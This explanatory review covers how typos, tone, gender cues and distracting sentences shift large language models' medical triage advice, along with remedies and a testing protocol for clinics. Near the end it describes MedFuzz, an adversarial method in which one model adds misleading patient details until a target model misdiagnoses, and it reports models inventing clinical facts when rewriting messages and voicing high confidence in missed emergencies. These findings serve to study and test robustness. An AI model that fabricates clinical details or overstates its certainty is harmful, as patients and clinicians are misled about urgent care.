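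Independent tests with other cases also found fewer missed emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used the same four levels of urgency and found under-triage in 23 of 415 replies to emergencies (5.5%), all of which recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbots often noted that the patient was getting much worse but justified waiting because a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. ChatGPT Health gave a similar reason for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

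## Why models react to surface features, and what reduces the effect

Many of the changes in advice described so far happened in borderline cases, where almost any edit can change the answer. That doesn't explain why some edits have more effect than others. Researchers have found that models learn links between sentence patterns and subjects, represent a patient's gender internally, and treat irrelevant remarks as clues.

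Telling a model to ignore typos, formatting and informal language has barely helped. Rewriting the message before the model answers works better, as does retraining the model, but both have drawbacks. Most of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the ones patients use, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internals only if its developer has released them.

### Borderline cases

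Suppose a model always gives the answer it considers more likely, and misspellings lower the log odds of "see a doctor", ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.4. The effect depends on where the model started:

| | Log odds, clean → misspelled | Probability of "see a doctor" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline patient | 0.08 → −0.32 | 52% → 42% | Changes to "stay at home" |
| Clear case | 2.94 → 2.54 | 95% → 93% | Still "see a doctor" |

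Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, measured shifts like these in MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that reads images and text. They asked it the same yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in different words. Rewording moved the log odds by 1.63 on average and changed the answer to 23 of 158 questions (14.6%). A shift of that size against the model's original answer would reverse it if that answer had a probability below 84%.

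Tests outside medicine also link unstable answers to low confidence. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) changed the order of the material rather than its wording. Answers that changed had lower average confidence than stable ones in 79 of 82 combinations of model and dataset. None of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed after reshuffling.

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four models that read pathology slides, but the changes roughly cancelled out, so average accuracy did not detectably change.

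The way a model handles borderline cases may also affect whether an edit makes its advice more or less urgent. *AcuityBench* (2026) includes 170 cases with two acceptable, neighbouring levels of urgency. When the models gave an acceptable answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 75% of the time, GPT-5.4 56% and GPT-5-mini 37%. A model that usually picks the more urgent level has more room to move down than up, so the same edit could lower the level of care one model recommends and raise it for another. This is a guess, because *AcuityBench* didn't test reworded cases, but it would help explain why the direction of the change varied so much between studies.

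Rewording a question can also change answers that a model gives with high confidence. When Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma-4B "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs), it gave "yes" a probability above 99.9%. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?", the probability of "yes" fell to 35%. They chose this example from answers that had changed, so it doesn't show how often shifts this large happen.

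### Style and subject in the training text

Models learn from text in which style is correlated with content. People may joke more about minor complaints than about emergencies, and false claims are probably rarer in hospital notes than in forum posts. A model that has learned such patterns could respond differently to two messages that state the same facts in different styles.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models can learn this kind of shortcut. They trained three OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own grammatical pattern. The models scored 0.92 to 0.94 out of 1 when a prompt used the usual pattern for its subject, but 0.40 to 0.51 when it used a pattern from another subject.

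The models still scored at least 0.90 when the researchers kept the grammatical pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, which shows that the models relied partly on grammar instead of meaning. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?"

Ordinary text doesn't tie each subject to one pattern so strictly, so these scores exaggerate the problem. Shaib and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick, which had not had this special training, but not on medical questions. No one yet knows whether models have learned to associate a casual style with mild illness.

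*PSF-Med* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from inside the model, that phrasing can change a medical answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan split MedGemma-4B's internal activity into thousands of features and compared them across 158 pairs of differently phrased questions that got different answers. One feature often changed sharply with the phrasing. Undoing that change moved the log odds 45% of the way back on average and restored the original answer in 23 pairs.

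It is unclear what this feature detects. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal language, while the other paper describes it as distinguishing questions about whether something is present from questions about ruling it out. Neither description fits the pleural effusion example, where the feature was inactive for one question and strongly active for the other, even though both questions are formal and ask about presence.

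Models also have internal components that correct typos. According to *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), some neurons in the early and late layers do this using nearby words, while others in the middle layers use the wider context. This may be why many typos do no harm.

### Finding a patient's gender inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers can use *activation patching*, copying some of them from one run of the model into another. If the output changes in the expected way, the copied numbers carried the relevant information.

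Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching to look for gender in OLMo-7B. When they asked the model to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, it made the patient a woman 94% of the time, compared with about 76% of real patients in the US. They then changed the patient's gender in three steps:

1. They ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" in layer 18, near the middle of the model.
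2. They asked for a new description of a patient with multiple sclerosis.
3. While the model processed the name of the disease, they replaced its activations in layer 18 with the saved ones.

The copied activations didn't switch the gender at their original strength, but at double strength every description was of a man, and the quality of the text hardly changed. Activations copied from the word "prostate" had the same effect. Information about race was spread over more layers and was harder to change.

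Patching also changed how often the model judged patients to be at risk of depression. The researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words and asked the model whether each patient was at risk. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "female" activations than with "male" ones (± 2.2), and 8.3 points more often with "Black" than with "White" (± 5.8). Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so some of the gender difference may reflect real diagnosis rates.

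The experiment shows that one older model represents gender and can use it in a medical answer. It doesn't show that typos or tone activate this representation, because the researchers supplied the gender themselves and doubled its strength. In the first MIT study, models could barely guess a patient's gender without explicit markers.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models react to signs of a user's identity in their writing. They placed each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations before yes-or-no questions about whether to seek care. Llama-3-70B responded significantly differently to Black and White users on nearly half of the questions. Overall, it was more likely to advise Black users to seek care.

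The researchers chose the medical questions on which each model was least certain, so the "nearly half" figure applies to borderline questions. The average shifts were also small. Judging by the published chart, they were around 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a probability of 50% to at most 52.5%. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the models may have reacted to what people discussed rather than how they wrote.

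### Small talk and other distractions

In an early test of distraction, Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024) added small talk to 122 medical exam questions (*Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*). They followed every sentence of a question with one about everyday life, such as "The person biked to the park and watched the birds for an hour." They asked each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

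Adding small talk to the questions lowered ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.8% to 56.6%. Most of the drop was on open-ended questions, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. ChatGPT-4 scored 75.4% with or without the small talk, which suggested that the problem might disappear as models improve.

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) later tested remarks that were harder to ignore, adding one irrelevant sentence that mentioned a medical term from a wrong answer. In one question, a patient joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as "a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o called this a crucial hint and wrongly chose the virus with single-stranded DNA.

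Accuracy fell by up to 17.9 points. General open models lost about 11 points on average and proprietary models about 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the most robust. Even adding passages from a medical textbook lowered most models' scores. In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), every model tested on neurosurgery exam questions also did worse after researchers added irrelevant medical-sounding text.

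These tests may overstate how much the problem affects ordinary conversations. Exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason, so it makes sense to treat every sentence in an exam question as a clue.

*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used even harder distractions. For each question, a model wrote several irrelevant sentences pointing to each wrong answer, and the researchers kept the one that most misled a reference model. Nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points. These losses show a worst case, not the likely effect of a patient's stray remark.

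Models use a mechanism called *attention* to draw on earlier words as they process later ones. When the researchers blocked attention to the added sentence, the average accuracy of four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to their scores without the sentence. In cases where the added sentence had turned a right answer into a wrong one, it was usually the sentence whose internal representation least resembled the rest of the case. The models therefore had information that could have identified the sentence as a distraction, even though it changed their answers.

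### Telling the model to ignore the style

Instructions haven't stopped models from reacting to irrelevant details, which suggests that the lack of an instruction isn't the only cause. Safrai and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 to list the relevant facts before answering, but its accuracy on questions with small talk stayed at about 56%. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant benefit from an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. In Hong and colleagues' hardest test, such an instruction slightly lowered the scores of all three models.

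In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, a patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. In its written reasoning, the model labeled the parrot a red herring, but then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells".

The patient-voice study by Singh and colleagues compared several remedies on the same cases. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the 11 models that could carry out all the remedies, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

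| | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction and reasoning | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Facts put into a fixed schema first | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Story rewritten as a vignette first | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

The instruction reduced the gap by 14%, but only by making the models less accurate on the clinical voice, with no improvement for patients. Adding step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap by 22% and raised accuracy for everyone. Singh and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction, so a different wording might reduce the gap more.

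### Rewriting the message before answering

In the vignette method, a model first rewrites the patient's story in clinical prose, leaving out money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. The same model then answers from the rewritten version without seeing the original.

The rewriting halved the gap. When the case of the shopkeeper with dementia was written in the cultural voice, it raised the number of models that gave the right diagnosis from two to eight. But the rewriting changes several things at once, including length, vocabulary and the exact question, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

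The models answered patients' stories correctly 58.6% of the time with either rewriting or step-by-step reasoning. The gap was smaller with rewriting because the models did worse on the clinical voice, so the smaller gap doesn't help patients. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but haven't tested the combination.

Rewriting also introduced false details. Of the rewritten patient stories, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, and half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more. Rewrites also added a vital sign, lab value or dose that wasn't in the story, in 29% of cases for the socioeconomic voice and 19% for the cultural voice. Each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. The researchers recommend keeping the patient's original words visible to the clinician.

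The rewrites also dropped other facts, keeping 96% of those in the clinical versions but only 81% to 84% of those in the patients' versions. In a sample the researchers checked, this loss accounted for the whole remaining gap.

The fixed schema, a form with fields such as symptoms, medications and lab results, lost even more. It narrowed the gap about as much as the vignette did, but accuracy fell for both kinds of voice. This form had no field for exposures, and its instructions required the model to remove home remedies, so a better form might lower accuracy less. Adding a reasoning step and medical calculators to the form lowered overall accuracy further.

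Spelling correction is a more limited kind of rewriting. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a system that raised software's F1 score for finding medical terms in pathology records from 0.60 to 0.85. The test did not cover medical advice. Correcting spelling can't remove the effect of tone, and a wrong correction could replace one drug name with another.

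### Blocking a distracting sentence

Hong and colleagues based a remedy on their finding about attention. Their method blocks each sentence of the case in turn to find the one that most affects the answer. It then ignores that sentence only if the model's internal representation of it doesn't fit the rest of the case.

In the hardest test, this raised the accuracy of three models by 16.7 to 22.8 points, compared with 2.8 to 15.0 for a rewriting method. Without distractions, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points on the same questions and by up to 4 points on another medical exam.

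The method suits a single stray remark, but not a tone or dialect that runs through the whole message. It could also discard important information. In the message about the swollen calf, "I flew home from Lisbon on Sunday" could look out of place among the symptoms, but it is a strong reason to suspect a clot.

### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with MedGemma-4B, using 500 pairs of X-ray questions and adjusting about 0.1% of the model's parameters. If p and p′ are the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the two wordings, and y is the correct answer, training minimised:

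½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)] − ln p(y) − ln p′(y)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The first part of the formula therefore penalises inconsistency, and the last two terms penalise wrong answers. When the researchers left out those two terms, the model learned to answer "yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

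Training with the full formula reduced the number of changed answers from 23 to 7 out of 158, while the number of correct answers fell only from 133 to 130. The average shift in log odds shrank from 1.63 to 0.33, and a shift of that size could reverse only answers with a probability below 58%. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the share of changed answers fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. The researchers compared the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so these drops reflect lower sensitivity to wording rather than random variation between runs.

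Two other changes to the same model helped less. In *PSF-Med*, switching off the phrasing-sensitive feature lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Putting every question into a standard template lowered the flip rate to 12.4%. The template must have left some differences in wording, perhaps "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", because identically worded questions would have received the same answer.

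A model that answers consistently may not be using the evidence. Rewording questions about whether a finding was present changed the answers of the larger MedGemma-27B about half as often as those of MedGemma-4B. But MedGemma-27B also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray.

All of these tests used yes-or-no questions about X-rays. No one appears to have published results on training a model to give consistent triage advice.

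### Asking the model several times

Running the same message several times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the model's sensitivity to wording and can increase that sensitivity for borderline patients.

If the model draws its answer at random for the borderline patient in the first example, it recommends a doctor in 52% of single runs for the clean message and 42% for the misspelled one. With a majority vote over 101 runs, the rates are about 66% and 5%, because voting removes much of the randomness that had hidden the effect of the spelling.

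Some systems' answers already vary little between runs. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), three runs of the same question agreed at least 99% of the time, so voting made almost no difference. Better instructions can also reduce variation. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage system based on written guidelines was correct on all ten runs for 47 of 50 scenarios, while a system using web search changed its answer in 13. Neither result shows how the systems react to rewording.

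Asking a model the same question in several wordings and taking the most common answer could make it less sensitive to wording, because the effects of the different wordings may cancel out. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3 Mini answered one exam question under five styles of instruction. Three of the answers were right, so a majority vote would have been right too. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, though, and they varied the instructions rather than the patient's words. Paraphrases of an anxious message might also all sound anxious, and voting would then not remove the effect of the tone.

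### Asking the patient

Unlike the other remedies, asking the patient a question can add information. If someone writes "I think my chest felt tight", the model can ask whether the tightness is still there instead of guessing what "I think" means. Asking should help most when a surface feature might be medically relevant or when words are missing.

The evidence for this is limited. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) mentions a system that simulated a consultation by asking itself follow-up questions, which reportedly made its diagnoses more accurate. But the system also answered those questions itself, so it gained no new information about the patient.

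A longer conversation can also change how a model uses new facts. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, researchers asked four models to divide a medical resource between two patients, then added a sentence about one of them. In three of the models, the new sentence had a different effect when the model could see its own earlier answer, often favouring the opposite patient.

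## What the changed advice could mean for patients

A changed recommendation harms a patient only if the new advice is wrong, someone acts on it, and the resulting delay or unneeded care affects the patient's health. Researchers have measured how often some kinds of rewording produce wrong advice, but their studies of whether people act on wrong advice cover only AI systems in general. Researchers know very little about how often wrong advice leads to injury.

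### From a changed answer to an injury

Suppose the patient with the swollen calf misspells a few words and a model tells her to rest the leg and wait. She comes to no harm if she sees a doctor anyway, or if she has only strained a muscle. If she has a clot and waits, part of it could break off and reach her lungs. The expected number of injuries is a product of several terms:

patients harmed = messages × share with the surface feature × wrong changes per message × share acted on × share of those that cause harm

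The rewording experiments estimate only the third term, and even that estimate relies on reference labels that can be disputed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to reassess 15 contested replies about triage. The physician's choice of care level fell within the answer key's accepted range in only 6 of them. These cases were deliberately difficult, but a model's advice also changes most easily in borderline cases, so some changes counted as wrong are probably moves between two defensible answers.

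The best figures on how often clinicians follow harmful advice from a language model come from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used one for decision support. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often an inappropriate medicine or a missing diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all encounters. A follow-up review found no patient who came to harm as a result. The study did not link these errors to wording, but it shows that clinicians can follow harmful advice many times without detectable injury to patients.

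Advice to stay at home also does less harm if it includes a warning about when to seek help. In 60% of the free-text replies in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, such as a glucose reading or whether chest tightness came back. A patient who gets such a reply has a second chance to reach a doctor. Studies that reduce each reply to yes or no can't show whether rewording the patient's message removes these warnings, and losing them might matter more than the change in the main recommendation.

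### Did rewording lead to less care or more?

The first MIT study reported that models recommended less care after rewording, while *Sense and Sensitivity*, the later benchmark with physicians, reported that they recommended more unnecessary care. Both findings can be true, because rewording can make a model more likely to miss needed care and also more likely to recommend unnecessary care.

The benchmark's published scores make it possible to estimate both. Let π be the share of patients who need a visit, s the share of those whom a model correctly tells to come in, and t the share of the others whom it correctly doesn't. Then:

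- accuracy = πs + (1 − π)t
- balanced accuracy = (s + t) / 2

Gourabathina and colleagues report both scores, and the most common answer was right for about 84.5% of patients. The table gives rough numbers per 1,000 patients before and after the gender swap, one of the rewrites they applied to every type of case. It is based on the assumption that the most common answer was "visit", which fits their finding that most of the models recommended too much care.

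| | Needed visits missed | Unneeded visits recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 45 → 52 | 15 → 31 |
| GPT-4o | 26 → 61 | 10 → 43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 → 14 | 96 → 115 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53 → 161 | 20 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 138 → 320 | 34 → 84 |
| MedGemma-27B | 245 → 243 | 54 → 59 |

Missed visits rose for four of the five models, and for Qwen and DeepSeek they rose far more than unneeded visits did. For GPT-4o, the comparison depends on whether errors are measured as rates or as numbers of patients. Among patients who didn't need a visit, the share it sent to one rose from 6% to 28%, while among those who did, the share it failed to send rose from 3% to 7%. But more than five times as many patients needed a visit, so each kind of error increased by about 35 patients.

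When an accurate model's answers become less stable, it will tend to stop recommending care to some patients who need it and start recommending care to some who don't, because any change to correct advice makes it wrong.

The researchers also counted different things. In the first MIT study, Gourabathina and colleagues calculated how often a model wrongly withdrew care but not how often it wrongly added it, so they could hardly have found an increase in unnecessary care. Their figures imply a net change close to zero in advice about managing at home and a shift of about four points away from recommending a visit.

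Four other differences between the studies could affect the direction:

- **The form of the answer.** In the first study, Llama-3-8B extracted the advice from free-text replies, while the benchmark asked for a direct yes or no. Extraction can make advice look less urgent, as it seems to have done with Fraile Navarro and colleagues' emergency cases. But it affects replies to the original messages too, so it explains a drop after rewording only if rewording also changes how the reply is written.
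- **The models.** No model appeared in both studies. The differences within the table are large enough that another selection of models could easily change the average direction.
- **The reference labels.** The first study used clinicians' written responses and the benchmark used physicians' votes. Labels determine which changes count as errors, but they can't explain how many answers moved towards less care.
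- **The cases.** The first study's triage test used only cases with a patient's message. Of the 671 cases physicians read in the benchmark, 448 were clinical vignettes. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, errors on cases with test results were mostly towards more care (76 judgements against 34), while errors on cases with only symptoms were almost evenly split (94 against 103).

Nobody has given the same rewritten messages to the same models in both answer formats, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. The benchmark didn't test typos, spacing or capitals, so its findings on unnecessary care may not apply to them.

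### Weighing missed care against unneeded care

A missed emergency is usually much worse than an unnecessary appointment. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that missing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, is orders of magnitude worse than doing an unneeded scan.

If missing needed care is k times as bad as an unneeded visit, a visit is worth recommending when the chance that the patient needs it is above 1 / (k + 1). If k is 20, the threshold is just under 5%. A good triage system will therefore recommend a visit to many people who turn out not to need one, and some of the advice that a benchmark counts as unnecessary care may be sensible caution.

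The harm from the changes in the table also depends on k. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gender swap added about 5 missed visits and 19 unneeded ones per 1,000 patients. The missed visits do more harm overall if each is at least four times as bad as an unneeded one. That seems likely for serious illnesses but not for minor complaints such as a mild rash, where waiting a week may do no harm.

Unneeded care can also harm patients. The patient may lose a day's pay, and a test can turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. When a clinic has no free appointments, an unneeded visit also delays someone else's care. A model that recommends a visit in response to every emotional message could therefore cause other patients to miss care, and none of these studies would detect it.

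### An estimate for 10,000 messages

Suppose patients send 10,000 messages, 14% of them contain typos, and typos cause 1.79 extra wrong "manage at home" answers per 100 cases, as in the first MIT study. Then:

10,000 × 0.14 × 0.0179 ≈ 25 patients

This is a useful indication of scale, but several of its assumptions could be badly wrong:

- **The share of messages with typos.** The 14% cited by Joshi and colleagues comes from a 2004 paper on search queries. If half of all messages contain a typo, the estimate rises to 90 patients.
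- **The amount of damage.** The MIT rule changed 3% of characters, which is about nine in a message of 300 characters. Many people make only one or two mistakes, which probably have less effect.
- **Chance.** The margin of error on the 1.79 is 1.59, so the result could be anywhere from 3 to 47 patients.
- **The patients with labels.** Among all the patients, and not only those with reference labels, typos caused just 0.96 extra changes towards less care per 100, right or wrong, which would give at most 13 patients.
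- **The kind of message.** Many health messages don't ask whether to seek care, and fewer of their senders may need it.
- **The models and the scoring.** Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and mistakes in extracting the advice could have affected the 1.79.

The estimate also counts only the patients who lost a recommendation they needed. In the same study, typos moved the answer towards care for 85 of the 1,400 misspelled messages, or about 6 per 100. Some of those patients presumably needed care and would have been told to stay at home without the typos. The net increase in patients who miss needed care could therefore be smaller than 25, and typos could even reduce the number.

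These wrong answers would injure only patients who followed them and were harmed by the delay in getting care. If patients followed 59% of them, as the Kenyan clinicians did with harmful advice, about 15 in 10,000 would stay at home when they shouldn't. If the delay harmed one in 20 of those patients, a figure invented for illustration, fewer than one patient in 10,000 would be injured.

### When members of the public used chatbots

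Patients don't pass on their symptoms perfectly or follow every piece of advice, so a chatbot's effect depends on the whole conversation. In a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public a medical scenario and asked them what was wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly Google.

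When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they identified the condition in 94.9% of them, according to Sivanathan and colleagues. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that these people also chose the right course of action less than half the time and did no better than the control group.

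The gap of about 60 percentage points is far too large for wording to explain. About half of the mistakes seemed to result from participants leaving out important information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they occurred, and the model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones. When a model's advice changes because those facts are missing, the cause is the missing information rather than a surface feature of the message.

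Sivanathan and colleagues also write that the models often named the correct condition during the conversation, but participants left it out of their final decisions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji separates such human causes from two faults in the models, which are focusing too narrowly on a single term and responding inconsistently to similar symptoms.

In the clearest example of inconsistency, two participants were given the same scenario of a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and described it to the chatbot in slightly different words. The chatbot told one that the problem was minor and told the other to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean, the lead author, said of such cases.

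The pair shows that people with the same illness can get dangerously different advice, but not why. A single word can be clinically important. If just one of the messages had described the headache as sudden, for example, it would have warranted more urgent advice, because sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Random variation could also have produced the difference. Sending each message to the model 20 times would show how much of the difference came from the wording.

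Missing information is probably the bigger danger, because models don't reliably detect it. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient's history was complete, models classed 5.2% of cases as not yet possible to decide. Removing 80% of the information raised that share to only 13.8%.

The participants were acting out invented illnesses, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully. The tested models are also out of date. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the tested ChatGPT model and that current ones are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help bring out missing facts, but they wouldn't necessarily make the advice less sensitive to tone or spelling.

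### Who bears the risk

If an error depends on how someone writes, the same people will encounter it repeatedly. Suppose two patients each message a model 20 times a year to ask whether to seek care. One makes typos in every message and the other in 14% of them. If each misspelled message carries an independent 1.79% risk of an extra wrong "manage at home" answer, the first patient has a 30% chance of getting at least one extra wrong answer during the year and the second has a 5% chance, a difference that an average over all patients would not show.

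The MIT researchers edited existing messages to imitate how vulnerable groups write, instead of collecting messages from these groups, so the size of the risk to each group is unknown. The same patient with limited English may also make spelling mistakes, leave out a symptom and misunderstand the reply, and no study has measured these effects together.

The harm from a wrong answer also depends on the patient's circumstances. Someone with a regular doctor, or a relative who is a nurse, can easily check a surprising recommendation. Someone who uses a chatbot because a visit is too expensive or too far away may get no other advice after being wrongly told to stay at home. An unneeded visit is also a greater burden for them.

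### Can clinicians catch these errors?

Clinician review can protect patients who write to a clinic, but not people who ask a consumer chatbot.

Clinicians are well placed to notice an error caused by typos, since they can read the patient's message and will usually understand it. But they have to read it closely enough to form their own opinion, because they can't tell from the draft alone that advice to rest is wrong, whereas they may notice a wrong dose or an invented test result.

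Physicians miss many errors in AI-written drafts. In a test reported by Medical Economics, only one of 20 primary care physicians caught and corrected all four errors. If the errors were equally hard to spot and the physicians equally careful, that would correspond to catching each error a little under half the time. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers warned that reviewers may become complacent because most drafts are fine.

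AI drafts may need more editing in real use than that trust suggests. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations, AI drafts often missed clinical context (Patient Care Online, 2026). Frequent editing could keep clinicians alert, but it also takes up much of the time the drafts save, which gives busy clinics a reason to check them less.

A clinic can't solve this by reviewing only the answers that the model itself rates as uncertain. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of replies, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

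A clinician's review may also come too late. If a model sorts incoming messages by urgency and puts a misspelled one at the bottom of the queue, a clinician who would have understood the message may not open it until the next day.

### Has anyone been injured?

None of the studies described so far traces an injury to a patient's spelling, formatting or tone. This is only weak evidence of safety, because almost all of them tested models on stored or invented cases and did not follow any patients.

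Such an injury would also be hard to recognise. The patient sends one message and gets one reply, so nobody sees what the model would have advised had the spelling been correct. Even an investigator with the original message and the same version of the model might only be able to estimate the probability that the typos changed the advice. Suppose repeated runs show that the model recommends staying at home 58% of the time for the misspelled message and 48% of the time for a corrected copy. If misspelling only ever pushes the advice towards staying at home, it accounts for 10 of every 58 such replies, which gives about a 17% chance that the typos changed this patient's advice.

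## How to test a clinical system before and after it is put to use

A hospital or developer can find out whether wording changes a system's advice by sending it two versions of the same messages and comparing the results. A few hundred messages are usually enough to find a large problem, but showing that a system is stable can take thousands. The steps are:

1. Choose the decision that matters, and define what counts as a change before running anything.
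2. Sample real messages from the service's own patients, with extra borderline cases.
3. Make altered versions that imitate what those patients really write.
4. Have clinicians who don't know the purpose of the test check that both versions state the same facts.
5. Send both versions through the whole product, each at least twice.
6. Count changes towards less care and more care separately, and have clinicians judge how serious they are.
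7. Report results for each group of patients, with margins of error.
8. Repeat the test after every update.

### Choosing the decision and the cases

The tester should score a decision that affects what happens to the patient. For a system that sorts portal messages, this is the message's place in the queue. For a chatbot, it is the recommendation in the reply, including any condition attached, as in "go to the emergency room if the reading is high". The tester should score replies in the product's usual format, because requiring a one-letter answer can change the result.

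Advice changes most often in borderline cases, so a test needs plenty of them. The tester can find them without relying on the system by asking three clinicians to triage each message. If the clinicians disagree about a message, the tester counts it as borderline.

The tester then needs to reweight the overall result to match the clinic's usual mix of messages. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's messages are borderline, but the tester makes them half of the sample. If the advice changes in 24% of borderline cases and 2% of clear ones, the flip rate is 13% in the test but 4.2% in the clinic's ordinary traffic. Publishing only the first figure would overstate the problem about threefold.

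### Four ways to make the altered versions

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that edit the text | Cheap, exact and repeatable | The errors may not look human |
| Rewrites by a language model | Can change tone and register | May add or lose medical facts |
| Natural messages | The errors are real | No matching clean version |
| Adversarial search | Finds rare failures | Doesn't show how often they occur |

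A tester can make the rules for adding errors more realistic by first reading a few hundred messages, counting each kind of error in them, and then adding the same kinds at the same rates. Such rules would often drop letters, which the MIT study's typo rule never did. They should not change numbers, because one wrong digit can change a dose.

When a language model writes the rewrites, much depends on its instructions. For MedPerturb, Gourabathina and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to make no other changes when it swapped or removed a patient's gender. Their instructions for the uncertain and colorful versions did not include this limit, which may be why those versions changed so much. The rewrites in *Sense and Sensitivity* are more careful but still artificial, which Gourabathina and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

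Real messages contain natural errors, but people who misspell words may also have different illnesses from people who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of spelling. The tester can instead take real misspelled messages, have someone correct only the spelling, and compare the system's advice on the two versions. Both versions then describe the same patient and illness. If the corrector has to guess what a word means, such as a garbled drug name, the pair should go in a separate group, because the correction may have added information. This method suits spelling and spacing better than tone, because making a frightened message calm requires rewriting it.

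### Searching for failures with MedFuzz

In an adversarial search, one model keeps editing a case until another model gets it wrong. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to attack GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. The attacking model was given the right answer and could add details about the patient, such as income, origin or habits, that didn't change that answer. After each failed attempt, it used the target's reasoning and confidence in each option to work out why the attempt had failed, then planned another.

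In one case, the target correctly diagnosed a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker then added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies, came from a region where another blood disorder, haemoglobin C, was more common, and had a history of thalassaemia. The target changed its diagnosis to haemoglobin C.

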